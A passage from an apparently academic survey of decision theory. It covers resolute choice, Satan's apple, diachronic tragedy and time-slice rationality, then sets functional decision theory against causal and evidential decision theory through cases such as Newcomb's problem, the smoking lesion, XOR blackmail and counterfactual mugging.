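McClennen's resolute chooser forms the intention and drinks. She can't adopt the plan of intending to drink and then not drinking, so she chooses the plan worth $990,000 over the one worth nothing and keeps to it. Gauthier agrees that she should drink, because she is better off keeping the commitment than if she had never made it.

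Bratman doesn't go this far. Writing about the puzzle in 1998, he proposed that a planner who is tempted to abandon a plan should consider how she will feel about her choice once the plan is over. If she plans to have one glass of wine with dinner and gives in to a second, she can expect to regret it by bedtime, so she should keep to her plan. Nora won't regret leaving the toxin alone, so she shouldn't drink it. Since she can foresee this, she can't rationally intend to drink it.

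It's hard to believe that Nora should make herself ill for a day when the money is already hers. McClennen can answer that the money wouldn't be hers if she were likely to think this way in the afternoon. But Joyce's Rachel could accept that answer and still pour the toxin away. The puzzle closely resembles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a scan of Nora's intention in place of the prediction, and people will probably judge the two cases alike. The toxin puzzle tests more directly whether plans bind, since the scanner detects the plan itself.

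### Satan's apple

Nora would at least be richer for drinking the toxin. In another case, someone who judges each choice separately loses nearly everything. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and Eve may take as many as she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible.

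Suppose that staying is worth 100 to her, the whole apple is worth 1, and each slice is half the size of the one before, starting with half the apple. Taking nothing is worth 100, taking the first ten slices is worth about 100.999, and taking all of them is worth 1. Satan tells her to consider slice 1. If she takes finitely many others, taking slice 1 as well gets her more apple and she can still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she'll have to leave anyway, and taking slice 1 still gets her more apple. The same is true of every other slice, so she takes them all and has to leave.

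If Eve has to choose all her slices at once, Satan is wrong to argue that she should take every slice because each is worth adding. That reasoning works with finitely many options. If your green trousers look better than any others with every combination of shirt and shoes, the best outfit must include them. But Eve has no best option, because she could always improve on a finite set of slices by adding another. Arntzenius and colleagues think that no exact number of slices is right, but that we might tell her to take some very large finite number.

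In the harder version, Eve decides about one slice at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can irrevocably bind herself at the start, she can commit to taking the first million slices and no more. If she can't, each choice should depend on how she expects it to affect her later ones. If taking slice 1 would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them, she should refuse. But if she is sure that none of her choices will influence the others, she should take every slice. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires Eve to make the choices that get her expelled.

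An ordinary plan wouldn't help her. She could resolve to stop after a million slices, but she would then have the same reason to take slice 1,000,001 as she had to take the earlier ones. Even a strong resolution would fail if she had a one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each later slice, independently of the others, because she would then be certain, for practical purposes, to take infinitely many.

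To make this easier to accept, the three philosophers replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each in charge of one slice and caring only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking slice 37, and the same goes for every other adviser. None of them has made a mistake, although together they have ruined her. EDT might tell adviser 37 to refuse if he thinks the others are so like him that his refusal is evidence of theirs, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, reject this. They conclude that Eve suffers "not for [her] irrationality", but because she can't bind herself.

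They also reject the idea that each of Eve's choices was rational but the sequence was not. People only face particular decisions at particular times, so a standard for whole sequences couldn't motivate anyone. If each of her choices was rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticising her.

### Diachronic tragedy

Hedden calls cases of this kind *diachronic tragedy*. A person prefers each step in a sequence when she comes to it, but at every point she would prefer a different available sequence. Two choices are enough, as in Hedden's version of an example from Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is a fervent leftist who knows that he'll be a fervent rightist at 60, when he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to the left, and at 60 he'll be able to give $50,000 to the right. If he does both, the donations cancel out. In the table, the first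 number in each cell shows how good the result is by his standards at 20, and the second by his standards at 60.

| | Gives to the right at 60 | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left at 20 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Doesn't | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

His younger and older selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by giving, whatever the other does, but both would rather he had kept the money.

Hedden counts only decisions as options, so whether the nobleman was irrational depends on each decision he made and what he believed when he made it. If he believed at 20 that he would carry out whatever he decided, he should have decided to give to the left and never to the right, and leaving the later question open was irrational. If he believed that nothing he decided at 20 would affect what he did at 60, both donations were rational. On Hedden's view, Eve's taking each slice can be rational for the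 same reason.

Bayesian philosophers have used this kind of loss to argue that rationality does apply over time. Suppose you are 50% confident of E, and 75% confident of H given E, but if you learn E you will become only 65% confident of H, which violates conditionalization. A bookmaker who knows this can offer you three bets:

| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, offered now | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
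| Bet 2, offered now | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, offered if you learn E | −$35 | +$65 | not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair when he offers it. Bet 3, for example, has an expected value of 0.65 × (−$35) + 0.35 × $65 = $0. If he adds a cent in your favor to each bet, you should accept each one, and you'll end up nearly $5 poorer whatever happens.

Hedden replies that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. Two prisoners who both defect get a result neither wanted, but we don't usually conclude that the pair is irrational. To treat your earlier and later selves differently, we would already have to assume that a person is subject to requirements that a group isn't. The obvious difference is that you care about your later self, while the prisoners may not care about each other. Hedden answers that your two selves lose money because they disagree about which bets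 will bring what they both want, not because they lack concern for each other.

McClennen would take the opposite lesson from the nobleman, since both of the nobleman's selves would gain if each kept to a plan of giving nothing. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also argues that we should reject the idea that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it befalls only people who can't bind themselves, and that this idea has surprising implications for other debates. For example, someone might prefer apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple. A trader can charge her ten cents for each of three swaps and leave her with the pie she started with. Many philosophers take this as proof that her preferences are irrational. But she too would have been safe if she could have bound herself to refuse the swaps, so by the same idea her loss wouldn't count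 against her preferences. Hedden accepts that the loss proves nothing, and thinks we need a separate argument against her preferences, such as that she can't have more reason to want each pie than the next all the way round the circle.

Eve's case makes it harder to rely on the loss alone. Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that a trader could exploit her in a similar way, although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences.

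### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that a flying arrow never moves because it occupies a single place at each instant, but arrows move over stretches of time. Podgorski is willing to grant that a person's mental state at each moment determines what she should believe at that moment, but he denies that this covers everything we criticise. You can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over an interval, and Podgorski thinks the same is true of some requirements of rationality, which apply to processes such as reasoning.

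In his main example, his friend Minnie loves to break promises, but superstition makes her keep any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today, the thirteenth, she promises to come to his party. He knows all this and begins to form a belief about whether she'll come, which takes a moment. Just as he finishes, he forgets the date. His evidence at that instant suggests that she won't come. But to conclude that she won't, he would have had to ignore excellent evidence while he was thinking, so it seems rational for him to have concluded that she will.

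He adds a case with lightning. One woman acquires some evidence and reasons her way to a new belief. A second woman begins the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning strikes her and she forgets the evidence. Lightning also happens to put a third woman into exactly that half-finished state, and she reasons from there to the belief. Between them, the second and third women go through every momentary state that the first did, but neither has formed a belief in response to evidence. If rationality judged agents only at a moment, this difference would have no rational significance.

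Podgorski's requirements concern how mental states cause one another, so they don't depend on personal identity. We can ask whether Lefty properly finished reasoning that Pre began without deciding whether they are the same person. Podgorski also doubts Hedden's account of Fickle Frank. If a person's beliefs are part of his evidence, Frank's evidence changes whenever he changes his mind. If his evidence is only what he is experiencing at the moment, it is too limited to support much of a view about quantum mechanics.

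Hedden replied that he found Podgorski's cases unconvincing, but allowed that there might be requirements on processes like reasoning. He thinks these would have to derive from the requirements on momentary states, so that a pattern of reasoning is rational because of the states it tends to produce. This seems a reasonable answer to the lightning case, since the first woman's method tends to lead to well-supported beliefs and being struck by lightning doesn't. It is less convincing about Minnie, where we judge that Podgorski reasoned well on that occasion, whatever evidence he had at the end.

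A symposium on Hedden's book brought further criticism from Döring and Eker (2017), in *Rationality, time and normativity*, and from Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, who found the book ingenious but "somewhat maddening". The objection closest to the theory of choice came from Snedegar, who argues in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) that there is at least one requirement over time, to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Suppose Nora intends to visit her sister on Sunday but never decides how to travel. At most moments during the week, there's nothing wrong with not having decided yet. A time-slice theorist can criticise her at the last moment when she could still leave, since she then intends to go but doesn't intend any means of getting there. The theorist can also criticise her earlier if she could see that delay would make the journey more expensive. But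 if waiting did no harm until it was too late, and she always expected to decide in time, the theorist will find it harder to explain what was wrong with her week.

The argument from personal identity may also count against requirements at a single moment, because these too depend on who is identical with whom. It is irrational for one person to believe both a claim and its denial, but not for one person to believe the claim and another its denial. Hedden, in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, grants that it is sometimes unclear whether there is one agent or several, and responds by proposing that there are vastly more agents than we thought. Someone who finds this hard to accept could keep requirements that depend on identity, both at a moment and over time, and accept that it is sometimes unclear whether they apply.

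### Grading policies at a moment

Even if only moments count, people have dispositions at every moment, so a theorist can ask which dispositions it is rational to have now. Hedden considers this as another way to deal with Fickle Frank. At each moment, it would be irrational for Frank to be *disposed* to abandon his current opinions for no reason. But people don't always act on their dispositions, so he may sometimes change his mind wildly without being irrational. Similarly, on the evening before the predictor examines her, it can be irrational for Nora to be disposed to take both boxes. This doesn't settle what she should do in the morning, because that is a question about another moment.

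An agent can also decide on a policy. Suppose that if Nora decides tonight to leave the $1,000 behind, she will be 60% likely to do so on seeing a full box, and that otherwise she will certainly take both boxes. In the transparent version, if the predictor foresees whether she would keep to her decision, deciding is worth about 0.6 × $990,010 + 0.4 × $11,000 = $598,406, and not deciding is worth $11,000. So she should decide on the policy tonight, even if she should abandon it when she sees the full box.

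Defenders of momentary versions of conditionalization often use "plan", "policy" and "disposition" interchangeably to describe it. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) argues that the difference matters, because conditionalizing is a bad plan, given how we naturally assess plans, but it is good to be disposed to conditionalize. If she is right, those who judge an agent only at a moment must still decide whether to assess her plans or her dispositions.

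Someone who rejects requirements over time could still hold that an act is rational only if it fits the best policy. Hedden thinks there is a uniquely rational set of probabilities to start from, before any evidence. In place of conditionalization, he proposes that your confidence in a claim should equal its starting probability given all the evidence you now have. The starting probabilities serve as a standard, so you need never have held them yourself. A policy theorist could use them to find the policy with the highest expected utility, and require you to do whatever it assigns to your present evidence. Updateless decision theory, which has people act on the policy that was best before the evidence came in, can take this form.

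The verdicts of such a theory don't depend on anything you planned, promised or believed in the past, so it is compatible with Synchronicity. McClennen's theory isn't, because a resolute chooser must already have adopted the plan she now follows. Gauthier's account of commitments isn't either. It gave Nora no reason to leave the $1,000 if she heard about the problem only after the forecast, whereas on the updateless theory she should leave it even then.

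## What changes when the algorithm is graded?

FDT doesn't rely on past commitments either. It gives Nora a reason to one-box even if she first hears of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has left, because she and the predictor's model of her compute the same function.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

FDT began as Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript *Timeless Decision Theory*. Some versions of CDT use graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects. Yudkowsky added computations to these graphs and represented the decision-maker as one of those computations. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as the product of a mostly unpublished dialogue among several collaborators. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski calls FDT an umbrella term for theories of this kind and says its vagueness was partly deliberate.

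Defenders of these theories want to one-box without accepting everything else that EDT recommends. The standard case against EDT is the *smoking lesion*, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In this imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Nora can't find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

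Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Given that she smokes, Nora is then 99% likely to get cancer. If she follows EDT, she values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000, the same values she puts on two-boxing and one-boxing. She therefore refrains, although this does nothing for her health. If she follows CDT, she smokes. Gibbard and Harper thought that a rational person has to treat the two problems alike. In both, something she can't affect settles whether she gets the million, and she only chooses whether to take a sure $1,000.

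Yudkowsky and Soares repeat an argument against this from the 2010 manuscript. Suppose a follower of CDT can bind herself to take only box B, before the predictor makes his forecast, and can bind herself not to smoke, before any cancer spreads. She would eagerly commit to one-boxing, because it makes her much more likely to get the million. She would decline to commit to not smoking, because it wouldn't improve her chances of survival. So the two problems must differ in a way that matters to a decision.

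An act-grader can accept all of this, since committing to one-box before the forecast is a different act from one-boxing after it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a difference between the predictor and the lesion that remains when it is too late to commit. They find it in how the million depends on Nora. The predictor builds an accurate model of her and reasons about what she will do, whereas the lesion involves no such model or reasoning.

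### Setting the output of a function

All three theories have the agent imagine one scenario for each option and choose the option whose scenario has the highest expected value. They differ over how she should build the scenarios. Suppose Nora has a model of her situation, with variables for her act, the forecast, the contents of box B and so on. Write V for the value of the outcome, E for its expected value, x for what she has observed and a for the option she is considering:

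EDT: E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

EDT's line uses conditional probabilities, as before. The "do" in the other two lines comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means she sets one variable to a value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Under CDT, she sets her physical act, so the forecast doesn't change. Under FDT, she sets the variable for the output of her decision function, whose inputs are her probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and her observations x.

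The graph has to show more than causes and effects. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when they both compute it. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her writing depends causally on the calculator. It also depends subjunctively on the sum, because she would write a different number if the sum had a different answer. The output of a calculator in Tokyo working out the same sum depends on it too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

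In Newcomb's problem, Nora first sets the output of her function to "one-box". Her act depends on this output, so she takes one box. The forecast depends on it too, so box B is 99% likely to be full, and the scenario is worth $990,000. She then sets the output to "two-box". Box B is now 99% likely to be empty, and the scenario is worth $11,000. She therefore outputs "one-box". She does not suppose that a signal travels back in time from her choice to the forecast.

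The model contains a variable for the output of a calculation that takes the model itself as an input. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how a structure can contain an accurate description of itself, so the apparent circularity isn't a problem. Nora also doesn't need to know the variable's value before she starts.

Once she has reasoned this way, she can be nearly certain that she will one-box and 99% confident that B is full. Pruss argued that a one-boxer who knows her own character should take both boxes. This argument doesn't persuade a follower of FDT, because to imagine taking both boxes she has to imagine her function giving a different output, and then B is probably empty.

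### Why she smokes

For the smoking lesion, Nora needs a different graph. Setting her output to "smoke" changes what she does but not whether she has the lesion or gets cancer, because neither of them computes her function. If she is 50% confident that she has the lesion, her chance of avoiding cancer is 50% whether or not she smokes. Refraining is worth $500,000 and smoking $501,000, so she smokes.

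Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation is slightly more complicated because the lesion has to influence people's choices somehow. They suppose that it makes people like smoking and that anyone without it would pay a dollar to avoid smoking. Nora might therefore be running either of two functions, one for each set of desires, and she can't tell which. If p is her probability of having the lesion, the output "smoke" from the function with the desire to smoke determines what she does only with probability p. Smoking is then better by p × $1,000, which is less than before but still positive.

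They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, because it requires people to be ignorant of their own desires, and because nobody would smoke in a population that followed EDT, so the correlation that deters EDT's followers from smoking wouldn't exist. They prefer a case called XOR Blackmail. Nora has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. Nora receives the letter, which explains all this.

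A follower of EDT pays. Given the letter, paying means that there are certainly no termites, and refusing means that there certainly are. But suppose one house in ten has termites:

| Output on reading the letter | House has termites (10%) | House has none (90%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $100,000 |

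Nora's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites, so a follower of FDT refuses to pay. A follower of CDT also refuses, because paying won't get rid of termites that are already there. The case is a stronger objection to EDT than the smoking lesion, since EDT still recommends paying even if Nora knows her own desires perfectly.

### Calculators and dominance

Two-boxers will object that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes Nora's act while holding the behaviour of her decision function fixed. They liken this to asking someone to imagine that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 shows 3159, although the sum is still 7336. Every method of imagining alternatives has its own kind of dominance. If we hold fixed the link between Nora's function and the forecast, taking both boxes makes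 her worse off. If we use EDT's method, not smoking "dominates" smoking. They conclude that dominance can't show which theory is right.

A blog post from June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, quotes an answer from Schwarz. When causal decision theorists ask what would happen if Nora one-boxed, they imagine her decision function outputting "one-box", not outputting "two-box" while her hand reaches for a single box. So they hold the forecast fixed, and forecasts can be wrong. This seems a good answer when the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, since a mistaken forecast is then an ordinary possibility. It is weaker for a perfect predictor who computes Nora's function, or for an exact copy of her. To evaluate one of her options in those cases, causal decision theorists have to imagine one function giving two different outputs for the same input.

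Levinstein and Soares use another case to show the drawback of this. Death tells Nora in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. Yesterday he perfectly predicted where she would be and decided whether to wait for her in Damascus or Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 to her and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under FDT, she dies wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

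CDT gives no such stable advice. If Nora expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, and fleeing looks better. As soon as she expects to flee, staying looks better. Joyce's solution is for her to deliberate until her probabilities settle, which happens when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay. Both options are then worth $499,500 by CDT's formula, although she knows that she will die. Now someone offers to sell her, for a dollar, a coin whose fall even Death can't predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has a 50% chance of surviving. But CDT's formula values that option at $499,500 too, so she doesn't buy the coin and is certain to die.

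Refusing the coin is hard to defend, but someone can accept it and still take both boxes. Spencer and Wells, who two-box, depart from CDT's formula in their two-button case. So the coin counts against CDT's formula without showing that algorithms are the right thing to grade.

### Algorithms, dispositions and policies

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph for a follower of EDT in which the forecast depends on the agent's predisposition. In their graph for a follower of FDT, it depends on the output of her function instead. Nora's disposition is a state she was in last night, which is why Joyce's Rachel can wish for a better one and still take the bill. The output of a function isn't a state anyone was ever in. Nora could have practised until she ran a different function, but that wouldn't have changed this one's output, just as nobody can change the sum of 6288 and 1048.

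A two-boxer therefore can't treat the output as just another fact about the past, like Nora's character. Levinstein and Soares go further and claim that she controls the output, and so also controls what a twin running the same algorithm does. Like the earlier argument about a program and its copy, this claim assumes that a choice can be free even if the past settles it. Without that assumption, the output's permanence counts against them, because it is odd to say that Nora controls something that could never have been different.

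She might instead ask what would happen if she used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this version because the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine him forecasting as though that function behaved like another one, which is no easier than imagining that it has a different output.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows how grading an output differs from grading a policy. Nora's model now has one variable for her output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one. She sees the million, so she sets only the variable for a full box. Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes on seeing B empty:

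| Output on seeing B full | If the predictor is right (99%) | If he is wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: q × $1,000 | $990,000 + q × $10 |
| Take both | B is empty: q × $1,000 | B is full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + q × $990 |

She should leave the $1,000 behind, whatever q is. Although she sees a full box, the calculation still includes scenarios in which she sees an empty one. Her observation determines which output she sets, but it doesn't remove any of the scenarios. For the same reason, FDT recommends taking a box that visibly contains a bomb in a case by MacAskill, if the predictor almost never makes mistakes.

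Someone grading policies would compare all four combinations of outputs at once. A follower of FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares model her here, compares the two outputs for one observation and estimates her output for the other. The best policy gives the same output for a full box as she does, so the two methods agree. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to compare whole policies because the results differ in some problems with several agents, such as Wei Dai's case of two copies who do best by choosing differently.

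### Supposing an output

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* includes parts of a referee report he wrote on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision.

One of Schwarz's complaints is that the paper confuses what would happen if Nora one-boxed with what would happen if FDT recommended one-boxing. Suppose she sees that B is empty. The natural answer to the first question is that she would get an empty box. Only the second question gives the answer that she would probably have found a million. The difference is even clearer in blackmail cases. Refusing to pay does well by FDT's standard because a blackmailer who foresees it won't bother her, so the scenarios that count in favour of refusing are ones in which she never refuses anything. Those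 scenarios can't be what would happen if she refused, since she would then be refusing. Schwarz advises dropping the claims about what would happen if she acted differently and speaking only of what would happen if FDT had a different output.

Defenders can accept this, and the formula above already fits it. But it weakens one of their claims. Joyce proved a *representation theorem*, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that his theorem covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that an agent who supposes an act becomes certain that she performs it, and in the blackmail case she doesn't.

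His other worry is about supposing something impossible. What Nora's function outputs for given inputs is a mathematical fact. If it outputs "one-box", then supposing that it outputs "two-box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

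In mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. Schwarz points out that if Nora's suppositions worked this way, supposing that her function output "two-box" would imply that box B is empty, but also that it contains a million and a round square. It is also unclear what else would change if her function had a different output for Newcomb's problem. If its output for the toxin puzzle changed too, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other. MacAskill thinks that a world in which a sum came out differently would have different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, which isn't what Nora is supposed to imagine.

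Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and either it or its denial is probably a contradiction. Nora's task is narrower because she only needs to know how the forecast would change.

This helps while Nora is still deliberating, because she is then as uncertain about her output as the mathematicians are about the conjecture. But the usual tool for such uncertainty is conditional probability, so she could ask how likely it is that B is full, given that her function outputs "one-box". Some functional decision theorists hope to define the theory this way. The June 2026 post argues that this would make FDT a kind of EDT. Suppose the predictor only checks whether Nora has a gene that two-boxers tend to have. Learning that her function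 outputs "one-box" would make her more confident that she lacks the gene, so she would one-box, although her reasoning played no part in the forecast. By the same method, she would also refuse to smoke.

The post considers repairing this by counting only what Nora's output reveals about other algorithms. It then imagines an algorithm that checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. Nora's output is evidence about that algorithm's output, so she would again refuse to smoke. FDT therefore needs a link between functions that is more than a correlation. Demski thinks that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved or refuted, answers the worry about coherent probabilities. But he concedes that so far it has produced only a conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT.

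### Whose algorithm is it?

Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people can avoid impossible suppositions altogether. His solution depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm". There are eight planets, and the number eight couldn't have been nine. But there could have been nine planets, and "the number of planets" would then have referred to nine. In the same way, "Nora's algorithm" could have referred to a different function. So Nora can suppose that her algorithm, whichever it is, outputs "two-box", which is possible because she might have had another algorithm. Schwarz had suggested something similar, that she suppose she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

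According to Kocurek, this is enough to get the answers FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the Damascus case. It also suits people who don't know exactly which function they compute, and that includes nearly everyone.

However, this version seems to grade something closer to a disposition. Nora imagines having been a different sort of agent when the predictor examined her, which would have changed his forecast. Rachel can reply that she can't now become that sort of agent. The change also threatens cooperation between twins. If two people came to compute the same function independently, the other would still have computed it even if one of them had computed a different function. Nora could then expect her twin to defect whatever she supposes about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares's version avoids this problem because both twins' choices depend on the one function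 whose output she varies.

Kocurek accepts that agents would still need counterpossibles if they were certain which function they compute and would remain certain whatever it output. A person might become this certain through years of therapy or brain scans. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might be this certain from the start, and designing such agents was one of the original motives for FDT.

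Schwarz had a further objection about these agents. If Nora supposes something that contradicts basic arithmetic and remains certain of the arithmetic, her probabilities no longer obey the laws of probability. Kocurek answers that the laws are stated in the theorist's language, in which "not" has its ordinary meaning. When Nora supposes something impossible, the theorist can describe her as temporarily reinterpreting her own words so that the supposition is true. Her probabilities can then be coherent in the theorist's terms, but this doesn't settle which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek admits that the answer depends on the context and that his proposal isn't a complete theory. He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which ways of making such suppositions serve them best.

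### Which predictors run Nora's algorithm?

FDT's reason for one-boxing applies only if the forecast depends on Nora's function. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't meet this condition. The predictor might know only where Nora comes from, and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. He might know what she chose last time, or have painted the clear box in her favourite colour so that she will struggle not to pick it up. The predictor doesn't run anything like her algorithm in any of these cases, so FDT treats the link between his forecast and her choice as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. EDT still favours one-boxing at these stakes if the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. MacAskill thinks the appeal of one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor makes the forecast.

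Demski replies that a defender of FDT needn't want to one-box against every predictor, and he suggests that the link between nationality and choice may be partly functional. Suppose Nora is Scottish, and she two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that a tenth of Scottish children read. If the reasoning she learned from it led to one-boxing instead, the other readers might one-box too, which would slightly change the figures used by a predictor who goes by nationality. A shift of 10% may be too small to change his forecast. So FDT's advice depends on details of the predictor's method that the usual description of Newcomb's problem leaves out, and defenders who found one-boxing obvious when they first heard the problem have to explain why those details matter.

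MacAskill also thinks that the line between correlation and prediction is too blurred for FDT's advice to depend on it. Suppose some physical process inclines people to one-box and also leads to money in the box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose that the process leads to money only because someone inspects it, sees that Nora will one-box and fills the box. FDT recommends one-boxing. We can imagine a series of cases between these two in which the inspector understands less and less of what he is doing, and somewhere in the series a tiny change reverses the advice. Demski answers that every theory that maximises expected utility has thresholds like this. An act worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1, and a slight change in their values can reverse the order. Demski's answer seems fair as long as the degree of dependence varies smoothly along the series. If a process either computes Nora's function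 or doesn't, the sudden reversal is harder to accept.

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks only our choice of interpretation settles which is right. If so, Nora should one-box on one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two-box on another.

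A defender can reply that for Nora's purposes the two calculators needn't run the same algorithm. It is enough that someone who knows one answer can deduce the other by a simple translation. Imagine twins whose programs are written in two languages that differ only in swapping upper and lower case. Each twin could prove that translation never changes what a program does, and so deduce that if her own program cooperates, her twin's does too. Nora has no similar way to deduce from her choice what other Scots will do.

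This test also helps with another of MacAskill's worries. Most accounts of computation rely on a mapping from physical states to steps in an algorithm, and with enough ingenuity one can find a mapping for almost anything. Some process in the US economy might match Nora's algorithm by accident, and she would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different output. But if finding the mapping takes as much work as observing the economy directly, knowing her output doesn't help anyone deduce anything about the economy. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this result, and he regards the problem as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He adds that anyone who thinks consciousness is a matter of computation also needs facts about which computations are taking place.

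The June 2026 post concludes from such problems that FDT is "a collection of suggestions" and gives no verdict in any case. It argues that even in Newcomb's problem, the predictor probably runs something that only resembles Nora's algorithm, and nobody can say what a similar function would output in an impossible world where hers was different. This conclusion seems too strong for exact copies, where there is only one function to consider. It is much more plausible for ordinary people and predictors, and Levinstein and Soares grant that a full statement of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms.

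Some defenders reply that CDT has the same gap. It takes the causal structure of a problem as given, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2010, and people also dispute what an intervention is and which alternative world is closest to ours. Demski adds that a robot facing an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two are on separate computers. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done this for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Other defenders concede the gap and propose narrower versions of the theory with exact definitions for particular kinds of problem.

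### A father's choice

Since a function can have many instances, a follower of FDT may have to consider what the function's output would mean in someone else's life. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that having one would make him miserable, but he also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might never have existed, and he values existing, even miserably.

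Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, life with a child is worth 60, and never having existed is worth 0. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his father made the same choice using the same function. If the function's output is "no child", his expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. If it is "have a child", he gets 60. So FDT recommends having a child. CDT recommends remaining childless, because he already exists whatever he does.

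Schwarz thinks followers of FDT do much worse here than followers of CDT. Defenders of FDT can answer that his comparison leaves out the people who were never born because their fathers' function output "no child". The father corresponds to the predictor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the son to someone who can already see the million. Anyone who thinks Nora should leave the $1,000 behind therefore has some reason to accept FDT's verdict here too. But the son gives up 40 to secure a life he already has, and nobody else gains from his misery.

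## Should the best policy be followed after it has turned out badly?

The man who has a child to secure his own existence follows a rule that would have been worth having before he was born. Nora does something similar when she sees the million and leaves the $1,000 behind, but her rule has made her rich. A rule can also be the best one in advance and then bring only a loss to the person who follows it. Anyone who judges acts by whether they follow the best policy has to say whether that person should still follow the rule.

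### Paying on tails

Vladimir Nesov described the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an honest predictor who can work out what people would do even in situations that never arise. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks Nora for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid him on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. Nothing else in her life will depend on her answer.

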